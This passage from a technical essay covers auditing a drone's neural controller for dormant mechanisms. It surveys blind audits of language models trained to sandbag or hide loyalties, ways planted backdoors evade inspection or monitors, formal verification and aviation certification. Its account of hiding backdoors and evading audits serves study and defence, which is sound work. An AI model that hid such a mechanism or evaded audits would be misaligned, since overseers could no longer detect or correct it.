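That false-alarm rate is too high for the drone. If the network issues 100 commands a second, the monitor would raise about ten false alarms a second. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response, and a drone can crash within a second. The monitor's accuracy also fell considerably when Guo and Huang added strong random noise to the controller's readings, so gusts or sensor faults missing from the recordings could also make it less accurate. The monitor detects unusual behaviour, which may be harmless or even a correct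 response to an emergency.

An auditor with access to the weights can also monitor the hidden units. Chen and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Vyas and colleagues that checks for anomalous patterns of neuron activity and needs both the controller's parameters and clean data. In the drone, a simple version would record each unit's normal range and raise an alarm when a unit leaves it. This would work well for the five dormant units, since any change in their output would be unusual, but less well for a mechanism that shares units with ordinary flight. False alarms also add up across units. If each of the 100 units leaves its range by chance once in 10,000 steps, up to 1% of steps would raise a false alarm.

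### Removing parts that normal flight does not use

The developers could also prune the five units, which means disabling them permanently by fixing each one at its constant. This would not change any of the recorded flights. Pruning requires access to the weights and enough clean data to show which units normal operation uses.

Published figures suggest that removing suspect parts can noticeably reduce normal performance. Chen and colleagues tested BIRD, a method that removes neurons sensitive to a backdoor and retrains the network, on two Atari games. In Pong, it raised the score under attack from 0.033 to 0.960 but lowered the normal score from 1.000 to 0.960. In Breakout, the score under attack rose from 16.25 to 19.90, while the normal score fell from 22.93 to 19.90, a loss of 13%. The retraining may account for some of these losses. Chen and colleagues were also proposing a competing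 method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Performance loss in rare conditions is harder to measure. Suppose the five units prevent a crash after a sensor fault that occurs in one flight in 10,000. Removing them would raise the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.11%. To detect this increase by the same statistical standard as for single knock-outs, the auditor would need about 1.6 million flights in each arm and a simulator that includes the fault.

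A verifier can sometimes prove that no reading within the operating conditions changes the output of the five units. Removing them then does no harm in those conditions and may give some protection outside them. But other units may contain the rest of the mechanism. Reese and colleagues report that nobody has solved the problem of removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance. The auditor should therefore treat the pruned network as a new controller and repeat the search for triggers.

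### Blind audits

Researchers who test a defence on backdoors they planted themselves know what they are looking for. Blind audits are a harder test because one team plants a mechanism and others look for it without knowing what it is.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Marks and colleagues gave teams different levels of access to a language model with a hidden objective. The exercise introduced a technique that later audits adopted, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. That message may reveal something that training has suppressed in the replies.

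In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built on this exercise and added harmless models to test for false alarms. Their red team prepared five language models. Two performed below their ability on some tests unless the input contained a certain marker. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits such as switching languages. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the underperforming models.

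The blue team first had 160 person-hours, in which they could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, while guessing by coin toss would average 2.5. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they recommended for deployment was one of the two that underperformed. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

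The most useful method was training a model on a single correct answer from the test in question. This restored full performance in both underperforming models but sometimes improved harmless ones too. The blue team ran out of time to try it everywhere, and later analysis suggested that it would probably have exposed the second model. The probes would have led to somewhat better predictions than the team's own, but they also reacted to harmless habits, and the team did not trust them. An auditor could try something similar with the drone by briefly training a copy on good flights in a condition where it performs suspiciously badly. A sudden large improvement would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of a hidden mechanism.

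Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. Another language model investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

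| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that sets up many user messages for the model to write | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| A method that shifts internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

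The best tools were black-box ones that produced a wide variety of inputs. White-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against confession. Casper and colleagues may still be right that white-box access permits closer scrutiny, but access is of little use without good tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence that the investigating model failed to use. Their success rates are generous because of the ten guesses, and their results don't measure false alarms because every model had a hidden behaviour.

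Published methods mostly fail to detect some planted mechanisms. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty when the auditors did not know whom it served, and rarely detected it even when the auditors knew.

Liu and Yang had much better results with smaller networks and other simple models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and mixed in eight clean ones. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, audited each model three times, seeing only that model's predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

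These prediction models are closer in size to the drone's network than language models are, but their flaws were not dormant. Even the rarest flaw affected about 1% of the patients in the training data, so ordinary queries could reveal it. The instructions also named the three kinds of flaw to look for. The auditor often raised false alarms, listing at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. Of all the reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the predefined check, although most of these were real effects too small to pass. The auditor of a drone should likewise have a program test each reported problem on the controller before anyone acts on it.

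None of these exercises used a physical controller. The US programme that Reese and colleagues describe came closer, because its competitions included agents trained by reinforcement learning. A blind audit of a drone would face difficulties that language models don't present, such as sensor noise, feedback from the drone's own movements and the cost of crashes.

### Where a trait sits can decide the verdict

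Eschmann and colleagues trained their drone network to imitate 1,000 others. A student network trained this way can pick up an unwanted trait from a teacher network even if the training data contain no reference to it. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that whether an audit can detect such a trait depends on which part of the student carries it.

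One of his checks takes place before the student is trained. It compares the direction of the first change that the training data would make to the student's weights, d₀, with the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when it acquired the trait, u:

$$\text{coverage}=\cos(d_0,u)$$

A value of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. In small image networks that shared their starting weights, the hidden layers carried the trait, and coverage predicted how much of it the student would acquire, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

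The check failed for language models that learned to favour a particular word. The output layer was essential to this trait because related words have similar weights there. A student built from a different base model acquired the trait as fully as a student with the same base, although its coverage was only 0.07, compared with 0.29. An auditor relying on coverage would have wrongly considered the student with the different base safer. Scanning the finished model for unusually likely words could find the trait.

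Neither check was adequate for a conditional behaviour, agreeing with a user's claims even when they are false. Four audits missed this behaviour in two families of language models. The student acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency. Madl then combined layers from different models to locate the tendency. The student's hidden layers kept it when he joined them to the original model's output layer, but the student's output layer had almost no effect when joined to the original model's hidden layers.

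Madl did not test controllers, but the same distinction could matter for the drone. A check of the output layer might reveal a steady pull to the left but miss a dive that happens only after the position reading jumps. If the check finds nothing, the auditor should record which layer it covered and which kinds of behaviour it could have detected. For behaviours that the hidden layers carry, Madl recommends controlling the teacher and the training process. If the drone's network was trained by imitation, the auditor should therefore find out where its teachers came from and, if possible, audit them too.

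## Whether the absence of an unwanted mechanism can be certified

If the search for triggers finds nothing, the drone's auditor might consider signing one of three statements:

- No unwanted behaviour appeared in the tests.
- No unwanted behaviour is possible within a stated range of inputs.
- The controller contains no unwanted mechanism.

Test results support a claim about what appeared during testing, and a mathematical proof can support a claim about a range of inputs. To claim that a network contains no unwanted mechanism, an auditor would have to establish its absence by inspecting the finished network, which is not possible in general.

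### What a series of clean tests supports

Suppose the auditor flies the drone n times in the simulator and never sees it dive without cause. If the true chance of such a dive is p per flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. This is where the 3/n limit for swap tests comes from:

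$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A run of 3,000 flights without a dive supports an upper limit of 0.1% on the probability of a dive per flight. A single dive in those flights would raise the limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of flights, or 0.16%.

To support a limit as low as one dive in a billion hours, the auditor needs about 3 billion flight hours without a dive, or 342,000 years of flying. A fleet of 10,000 drones flying day and night would take 34 years. A simulator running 10,000 copies at 100 times real speed would take about four months, but the result would apply to the simulator, and the auditor would need separate evidence that real flights match it that closely.

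The limit holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Suppose 1% of real flights take place in conditions that the simulator lacks. The tests provide no evidence about those flights, so the limit for all flights rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The test flights must also be independent. If the auditor builds 3,000 flights from 30 wind recordings, and whether the drone dives depends only on the wind, there are effectively 30 trials and the limit is 10%. The limit also does not apply to dives that somebody can cause on purpose.

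Aviation engineers also check ordinary software by measuring structural coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests have run, because code that no test runs may contain a function nobody asked for. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, warns that this does not work for neural networks, because tests reach 100% coverage too easily. The drone's flight computer does the same multiplications for every reading, so a fraction of a second of flight runs all the code, including the code for the five dormant units. Engineers also trace each piece of ordinary software back to a requirement, but Cofer points out that they can't do this for a neuron or a weight, since neither represents a design choice.

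### Proof over a whole range of inputs

Verifiers can certify small circuits, and they can also check a whole controller. Unless they run out of time, they either prove that a forbidden output cannot occur within a stated range or find an input that causes it.

Suppose a reading x between −1 and 1 feeds two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, which each output x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The motor correction is h₁ − h₂, and the auditor wants to prove that it never exceeds 0.5. Considered separately, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, which only shows that the correction lies between −1 and 1. This bound is too loose to prove the limit, so the verifier splits the range of x at zero. If x is zero or negative, both units output 0 and the correction is 0. If x is positive, both output x and the correction is again 0. Together, the two cases prove the limit for all of the infinitely many readings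 in the range.

Every unit that might be either on or off within the range can require such a split, and each split doubles the number of cases. Splitting on all 100 of the drone's units would produce about 10³⁰ cases. Within a narrow range, though, most units stay on or stay off. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which describes a verifier for controllers, mentions a network of 500 neurons in which only seven were undecided on the first pass, leaving at most 128 cases.

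A proof of this kind covers mechanisms that nobody has identified. Suppose the drone's network receives the latest position reading and the one before it, and the verifier proves that no two readings up to 10 metres apart make it command a steep descent. Then nothing in the network, including the five dormant units, can cause that command within that range, even if the auditor doesn't know the units exist. But the proof covers only steep descents and only jumps of up to 10 metres between readings. The units could still respond to a small jump by steering the drone sideways out of its permitted area, or to an 11-metre jump by diving.

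### A collision-avoidance network that failed the check

*Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, 2023) applied the verifier Marabou to a network that steers one aircraft away from another. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units and was trained by reinforcement learning. It had already flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft.

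The aircraft were supposed to stay at least 2,000 metres apart. Proving this for a whole encounter would require tracking both aircraft over time, and no algorithm can settle every question of that kind. Liu and colleagues instead asked whether the network could choose a turn that brings the aircraft closer when they are exactly 2,000 metres apart.

They worked out how the distance changes. With equal speeds and the intruder on the right, the aircraft avoid getting closer if

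$$\omega\,\Delta t\le\psi$$

where ω is the rate of turn to the right, Δt is one second, and ψ is the intruder's heading minus the aircraft's own. If the intruder's heading is 2° further to the right, for example, the paths are separating slightly, but a 3° right turn makes them converge. The network can turn the aircraft by at most 3° a second, so its choice matters only when the headings differ by less than that. Liu and colleagues searched only those cases, in which a safe turn was available.

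They found unsafe turns at every intruder angle they sampled. They also tested six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach, and in five of them the network could produce an output that contradicted their expectations. According to Cofer's summary, the aircraft did always turn away from an intruder flying close by in the same direction. In another test, changing the scaled inputs by 0.02 could switch the command from a hard left turn to a right turn.

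Liu and colleagues think the training simulator rarely brought the two aircraft to the 2,000-metre boundary, so the network had little practice there. That would make the failure an accident of training. They found it without examining what any neuron does, but they did not show that each of the unsafe situations would arise in a real encounter. They also had to fix one input angle in each run, because Marabou accepts only linear conditions. If they had found no unsafe turn, their proof would have covered only the angles they tried.

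### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 verifiers performed on a shared set of problems. The best one settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Networks for control and steering were much smaller:

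| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | The controller keeps bringing the drone back towards its target |
| Nine common control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A system that starts in a safe state stays safe |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Various safety properties of the network's advice |
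| Taxiing an aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | The steering stays close to a simple formula |

The drone's network is within this range of sizes, but size matters less than how wide a set of inputs the proof must cover. For large image networks, the problems typically allow only tiny changes to one picture, such as 1/255 of each pixel's range. Even then, when the organisers tried the winning verifier on six image classifiers built to be easy to certify, 5% of 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. The quadrotor problem covers a much larger region of states, but the quadrotor moves in only two dimensions, and a small network approximates the laws of motion. A proof about that network applies to a real quadrotor only as far as the approximation is accurate.

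The auditor also has to trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once, and one early-stage program did so 955 times. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so a false proof may go unnoticed unless another program finds a valid counterexample. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote most of the runner-up's code in two months, and no errors turned up in that program's results. An auditor should run at least two independently written verifiers. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to write out their proofs so that other programs can check them.

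Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the result can depend on the order of the calculations. If a proof shows that a command stays just below its limit, the command that the flight computer calculates might still exceed it. The auditor can guard against this by proving a slightly stricter limit.

Some properties are also hard to write down. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists this as a current challenge, along with the size of networks. Until a new version came out in 2026, for example, the competition's standard format could not directly express a property that compares two runs of the same network, such as "a larger position error never produces a weaker correction".

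### From single commands to whole flights

A safe command at every moment does not guarantee a safe flight, because each command affects the next readings. To cover a flight, a verifier can start with a box that contains every possible starting state, calculate a box that contains every state one step later, and repeat. Each new box is usually a little too large, and the excess compounds. If each step adds 5% to the width, the box will be about 130 times too wide after 100 steps, or one second of flight at 100 commands a second.

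A proof about a single step can avoid this build-up. If every state in a safe region leads to another state in the same region, a drone that starts there never leaves. The proofs for the nine control tasks in the table work this way, and they have to cover the entire range of states. It is difficult to find a region that has this property and is large enough to be useful.

In both approaches, the verifier needs equations for the drone as well as its network. *Closing the Loop* reports that on a standard set of control problems, most of the looseness in the bounds came from the equations of motion, because the controllers were small by comparison. Splitting cases by neuron therefore didn't help. The drone's aerodynamics may likewise loosen the bounds more than its 100 hidden units do.

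Researchers have proved some whole encounters safe. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) covered five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks together with the logic that switches between them. It proved safety in every proposed scenario, even when the aircraft's starting position was uncertain, but other scenarios would need their own proofs.

### Proving that complexity is unnecessary

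To certify that a controller has no unwanted mechanism by stripping it down, an auditor would have to prove that the removed units are unnecessary for every possible sensor reading. Even if the drone flies the same way with only 40 of its 100 units, and the auditor can explain all 40, the other 60 could still contain a mechanism that responds to readings the auditor hasn't tested.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies a related question: when an input can be removed from a system without changing its decisions. In one example, a controller reads two hazard sensors. It brakes if they read 00, steers if they read 01, and continues if they read 10 or 11. Without the second sensor, 00 and 01 look the same, so no rule can choose correctly in both cases. A single pair like this proves that the controller needs the sensor. If only 00 and 11 ever occur, either sensor alone is enough.

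Proving that an input is unnecessary means showing that no such pair exists. Simas proved that this problem is coNP-complete for systems described as logic circuits, even with only two possible actions. A conflicting pair is quick to check once found, but every known method guaranteed to rule one out can take time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 60 two-valued inputs, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations.

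Internal parts are at least as hard to rule out as inputs. If a part only passes on one input, holding it constant has the same effect as ignoring that input, so a fast method that could always tell whether a part is unnecessary would also solve Simas's problem. An auditor looking for the smallest circuit must also choose which parts to keep, and Simas shows that this choice can add to the difficulty. When some combinations of inputs can't occur, finding a small enough set to keep belongs to a class of problems that most researchers think is harder still. Unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation of the smallest number of inputs in such circuits.

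These results concern the worst case, and a particular controller may be much easier to certify. Simas examined a classifier of handwritten digits that reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, it made the same decisions with only 11 of the blocks. It needed 15 to do so on all 4.3 billion possible images, and Simas found a conflicting pair of images for each of the four extra blocks. He could check all the possible images without listing them because the classifier was a set of decision trees, which, unlike a neural network, come with the images already divided into boxes that share a prediction.

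If the auditor can prove that one of the drone's inputs never affects the motor commands, no trigger can arrive through that input. But stripping the controller down to 40 units can't establish that it has no unwanted mechanism, because those units could both fly the drone and respond to a trigger.

### Backdoors that leave nothing to find

Cryptographers have studied what inspection can reveal when the maker of a network wants to hide something. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient program can find an input on which the network differs from an honestly trained version when all it can do is try inputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient program can tell the two networks apart even when it can read every weight. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

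*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier and a white-box undetectable one in certain simple networks that use random weights.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves under similar assumptions that a malicious trainer can backdoor many deep networks with a fixed random first layer so that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish their weights from those of honestly trained networks.

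The 2026 backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that produces almost the same output. Somebody could use such a pair to make the network respond to a dangerous situation as if it were ordinary. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time, whereas the trainer of a backdoored network knows where they are. Inspecting a network won't reveal whether its trainer has this knowledge.

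For these networks, saying that the controller contains no unwanted mechanism is therefore a claim about its history rather than its weights. Two networks could have identical weights even if only one had a trainer who knows the pairs. An auditor cannot tell them apart by inspecting the finished networks, however well the auditor understands their parts.

The theorems are much less of an obstacle to proofs about a stated range. If a verifier proves that a network cannot issue a forbidden command within that range, no backdoor can make it do so, whoever trained it. In the 2026 setting, a verifier with enough time would find the dangerous pairs in the honest network too, and the auditor could reject both networks without knowing which one had a malicious trainer. However, Goldwasser and colleagues show that efficient programs may be unable to distinguish a network in which a tiny change can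 alter the answer for every input from a network without this weakness. A verifier could find the difference in a small network by checking every case, but this would take too long in a large one.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems assume a malicious trainer who designs the mechanism to escape detection. They don't show that a mechanism that arose by accident would be equally well hidden. An auditor who trusts the drone's developers would still find it difficult to rule out unnecessary parts, but not because someone had used cryptography to hide them.

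The white-box theorems apply only to particular networks. The 2026 result requires a first layer that stays random throughout training and compresses its inputs into fewer numbers. A drone's network usually expands its inputs, perhaps from 20 readings to 64 or 100 units, and training adjusts all of its weights. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that, for one of the 2022 white-box backdoors, outsiders can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even more strongly than the backdoor does, so the trainer's secret gives no real advantage.

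This is only limited reassurance, because researchers have since extended the results to more kinds of network, including language models, although Bogdanov and colleagues consider that extension far from practical. They also mention two 2026 papers with backdoors for more realistic image classifiers. Networks that no theorem covers can also be hard to inspect, as the blind audits of language models showed.

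### Controlling the training

The client doesn't need to trust a trainer who has no chance to plant a backdoor. In the white-box results, the malicious trainer can use the agreed data and training program and tamper only with the random numbers. Repeating the training with the same random numbers would therefore reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, that the trainer could prove they were drawn fairly, or that several independent servers could generate them together, in which case only one server needs to be honest. The trainer would also have to prove that the program ran correctly, which takes considerably more computing than the training.

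For a network as small as the drone's, the auditor could rerun the training with new random numbers and deploy the result. The new network could not contain a backdoor that relied on the developers' choice of random numbers, but it could still inherit one from the simulator, the reward formula or the teacher networks. Any rare situation that led the first network to learn a bad habit could also lead the new one to learn it. The new network is also a different controller, so the auditor would have to find its necessary parts from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly argue that checking the computation is much less useful when the client also relies on the provider's expertise to decide how to train the network.

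A little extra training of the finished network is a weaker measure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their black-box backdoor can survive it. They also analysed adding random noise to each input. This can disrupt a backdoor that depends on tiny changes to the input, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works.

### Cleaning a controller without finding anything

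*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

The starting point is an old trick for correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers, wrapping the total round like the hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results, in which u cancels out. Each of the three calculations uses inputs that look random, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with many values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. This works even if somebody deliberately spoiled the answer for x and y, because the user would almost never have the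 program calculate that sum directly.

This works because addition ties the answer for one input to the answers for others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for tasks in which the correct outputs are close to a linear formula, a polynomial, or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. Their methods only need to query the suspect network and assume nothing about it that the user can't check. They guarantee that the cleaned outputs are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the network had a backdoor.

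A linear formula may describe the right motor commands well while the drone hovers, but then engineers could fly the drone with the formula instead of the network. Cleaning is useful only where it takes less work than relearning the task. The theory also assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, while a drone's readings depend on its earlier commands, and no result yet covers a controller in flight.

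### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A monitor in the drone has an easier task than an auditor, because it only has to judge the current reading. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed when this is possible, using a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function that answers 0 or 1.
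2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer for the trigger and differs from the clean one on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the functions the attacker can choose from. This is the largest number of inputs for which those functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s, so it measures how flexible they are. The best possible defence fails with a probability of roughly

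$$\text{constant}\times\text{VC dimension}\times\varepsilon$$

up to a half, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The defence takes a small random sample of the suspect function's answers, uses it to predict the answer for the current input, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender raises an alarm. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, a small sample will probably miss them all, and the predictions will then reflect the clean function.

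Random testing and this defence complement each other. Suppose the VC dimension is 10,000. If a backdoor affects one input in a billion, the defence fails with a probability of around one in 100,000, ignoring the constant. If the backdoor affects one input in 1,000, the defence may be useless, but about 3,000 random tests would probably hit such an input. The auditor could then find the backdoor, provided they can recognise the wrong answer.

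With realistic computing power, the results depend more on the type of function. Christiano and colleagues proved that if a fast algorithm can learn a class of functions, a fast defence also exists for that class. Under cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence works for all logic circuits of moderate size. General neural networks can simulate such circuits, so probably no fast defence works for all neural networks either.

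The weakest point in applying this to the drone is the assumption that the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues need it because an attacker who could choose both the clean function and the trigger could make the clean and backdoored cases look identical. A real attacker might well choose the trigger, such as a jump in position that a cheap radio transmitter can cause. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the task, and their defence needs the task to have a simple structure. Neither theory covers an attacker who controls the trigger in a task as complicated as flying.

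### Choosing a controller that can be checked

The developers could also choose a type of controller that is easier to check. Christiano and colleagues found that if all inputs are equally likely, a monitor can defend a decision tree of moderate size in the time it takes to run the tree once. Simas's digit classifier was easy to check for a similar reason. However, a decision tree that flies a drone may perform worse than a neural network, or need so many branches that it is no longer easier to check.

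Cofer thinks engineers may be able to show that simple networks that read a few sensors with known limits have no unintended functions. They could use formal proof, ordinary mathematics or very dense testing. A computer can test all one million combinations of two readings with 1,000 levels each, but not the 10²⁰ combinations of twenty readings with only ten levels each.

ACAS Xu has a further advantage, because its networks replace a large table that already gives the right advice for each situation. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier study that used formal tools to show that the network matches the table. When the specification is this complete, a proof over the whole input range leaves almost no room for an unwanted function. A drone controller trained on a reward formula has no such table to check against.

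The developers can also limit what any mechanism could do by adding protection outside the network. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance system that checks the network's flight plan and switches to a backup planner if the plan is unsafe. His team's demonstrations included a deliberately defective network. With this design, the auditor can concentrate on proving that the checker and the backup work, which is easier if engineers wrote both by hand. The auditor must also prove that the switch always happens early enough for the backup to recover. For a drone flying 2 metres above the ground, the time available may be only a fraction of a second.

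## Writing the audit finding and deciding on deployment

Suppose the drone's auditor has finished the knock-outs, the swaps and the search for triggers, and three hidden units remain necessary but unexplained. The auditor has to describe them in a document that somebody can act on, and the owner has to decide whether to fly the drone. Aviation has rules for software with no stated purpose, and some of the reasoning behind them also applies to trained networks.

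### Dead and deactivated code

The main software standard for aircraft is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have matching guidance based on it. EASA's is *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

Dead code is code left in a program by mistake that no input can cause to run. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* gives two typical causes, an error in an algorithm and the remains of an abandoned approach, and notes that the standard accepts neither as an excuse. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) reports that the current edition of the standard widened the rule to "extraneous code", which covers any code introduced by an error, whether or not it can run. Developers must remove this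 code unless they can show that it is absent from the program loaded onto the aircraft and they have procedures to keep it out of later releases.

Deactivated code is code that developers include on purpose but don't intend to run in this aircraft, such as code for an optional sensor that the aircraft doesn't carry. Developers may keep it. Under the previous edition of the standard, their design description had to explain what prevents the code from being enabled in the aircraft's computer, according to Johnson's *Software Development*.

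NASA's advice on its own software leaves more room for judgement. The agency recommends removing dead code if possible, and its *Dead Code Exclusion* describes analyzing what the unused code does and the benefits and drawbacks of leaving it in.

An unexplained necessary unit is neither dead nor deactivated code, because it runs at every step and the drone needs it. The rule for parameter data (tables that developers load separately from the program) is a closer match. Developers must verify that such a file meets its requirements and contains no unintended element. They could not check a file of network weights this way, since no single weight traces back to a requirement.

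### The three Overarching Properties

At a 2015 workshop, the FAA began work on a more general basis for approval, which led to three Overarching Properties. A product that has all three should be fit for approval. Holloway (2019) sets them out in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, but stresses that his document is not official guidance.

| Property | Condition | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
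| Intent | The defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour | The written requirements capture everything that the owner, the regulator and the safety engineers need |
| Correctness | The implementation is correct with respect to that defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions | The drone meets its requirements in all known normal and abnormal conditions |
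| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact | Nothing extra in the controller undermines the safety assessment |

The defined intended behaviour is what the stakeholders want, written down, usually as a set of requirements. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. In that assessment, engineers list the ways the system can fail, classify each by severity, and show that the design meets the resulting safety objectives. Innocuity therefore allows extra parts, and even extra behaviour, as long as the safety assessment still holds.

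Holloway gives two reasons for allowing unneeded parts. A developer may reuse an existing component and need only some of it, and design decisions create further requirements that safety engineers must examine. Neither reason quite describes a unit that was produced by training and that the controller depends on. Holloway also requires the safety assessment to cover the whole implementation, because someone who studied only the unneeded parts could miss how they interact with the needed ones.

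Nobody has proved that the three properties are sufficient. Since 2016, supporters of the properties have challenged sceptics to describe a product that has all three but should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had done so. Holloway accepts that the lack of a counterexample is suggestive rather than conclusive.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the properties are too abstract to use for certification until somebody refines them. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, list this objection among five common misconceptions and answer it with 14 case studies. But the engineers in those studies had to supply the detailed arguments themselves, so the two positions are closer than they seem, and a case study doesn't amount to an approval.

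The other four misconceptions are that the properties are new ideas, that they apply only to aviation, that they suit a checklist, and that they are other names for qualities such as robustness. The checklist misconception matters most to an auditor. A checklist works when engineers and regulators already agree on what evidence is enough. They don't yet agree on this for trained controllers, so the applicant has to argue that the chosen evidence is sufficient. Writing "all 100 units knocked out" doesn't by itself show that it is.

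One of the 14 cases was a network that monitors the health of an aircraft's backup battery. The engineers did not have representative enough data to fully demonstrate intent and correctness, but they did establish innocuity, meaning that the network was harmless. Showing that a flight controller is harmless without showing that it works well is much harder, because a drone whose controller works badly may crash.

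### Which property covers an unexplained necessary unit

Suppose the drone is required to stay within 1 metre of its target in winds of up to 8 metres per second, and it can't do this without hidden unit 37. No requirement mentions unit 37. Whether innocuity applies depends on whether the defined intended behaviour "requires" the unit.

One can argue that the unit isn't required, because a different network could meet the same requirement without any such unit. On that view the unit is an extra, and innocuity covers it. The auditor would then need evidence about everything the unit could do, including its response to readings that never occurred in the tests. That evidence might be a limit on how far the unit can shift a motor command, a proof over a stated range of readings, or protection outside the network.

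The opposite argument is that this particular controller can't meet the requirement without unit 37, so the requirement does call for the unit. Correctness then covers it, and the auditor would need flights and proofs showing that the whole controller meets its requirements under foreseeable conditions, but no separate evidence about the unit.

Both readings cause problems if the auditor applies them strictly. The innocuity reading would count the entire network as an extra, because the requirements don't mention any of the drone's 100 units. The correctness reading could miss a dormant mechanism that shares a unit with ordinary flight. If unit 37 steadies the drone in gusts and also starts a dive when the measured position jumps by 11 metres, gust tests would show that the drone needs the unit but wouldn't reveal the dive.

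Daw and Holloway's discussion of machine learning suggests a better way to divide the evidence, by behaviour instead of by part. They place methods for ensuring robustness under correctness, and safety on inputs beyond the tested bounds under innocuity. Unit 37's work in gusts then falls under correctness, and whatever else it can do falls under innocuity. This is probably the most useful reading for an auditor, because showing that a unit is necessary doesn't exempt it from scrutiny. It also fits Holloway's demand that the safety assessment cover everything.

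### A runway-alignment system at the highest criticality level

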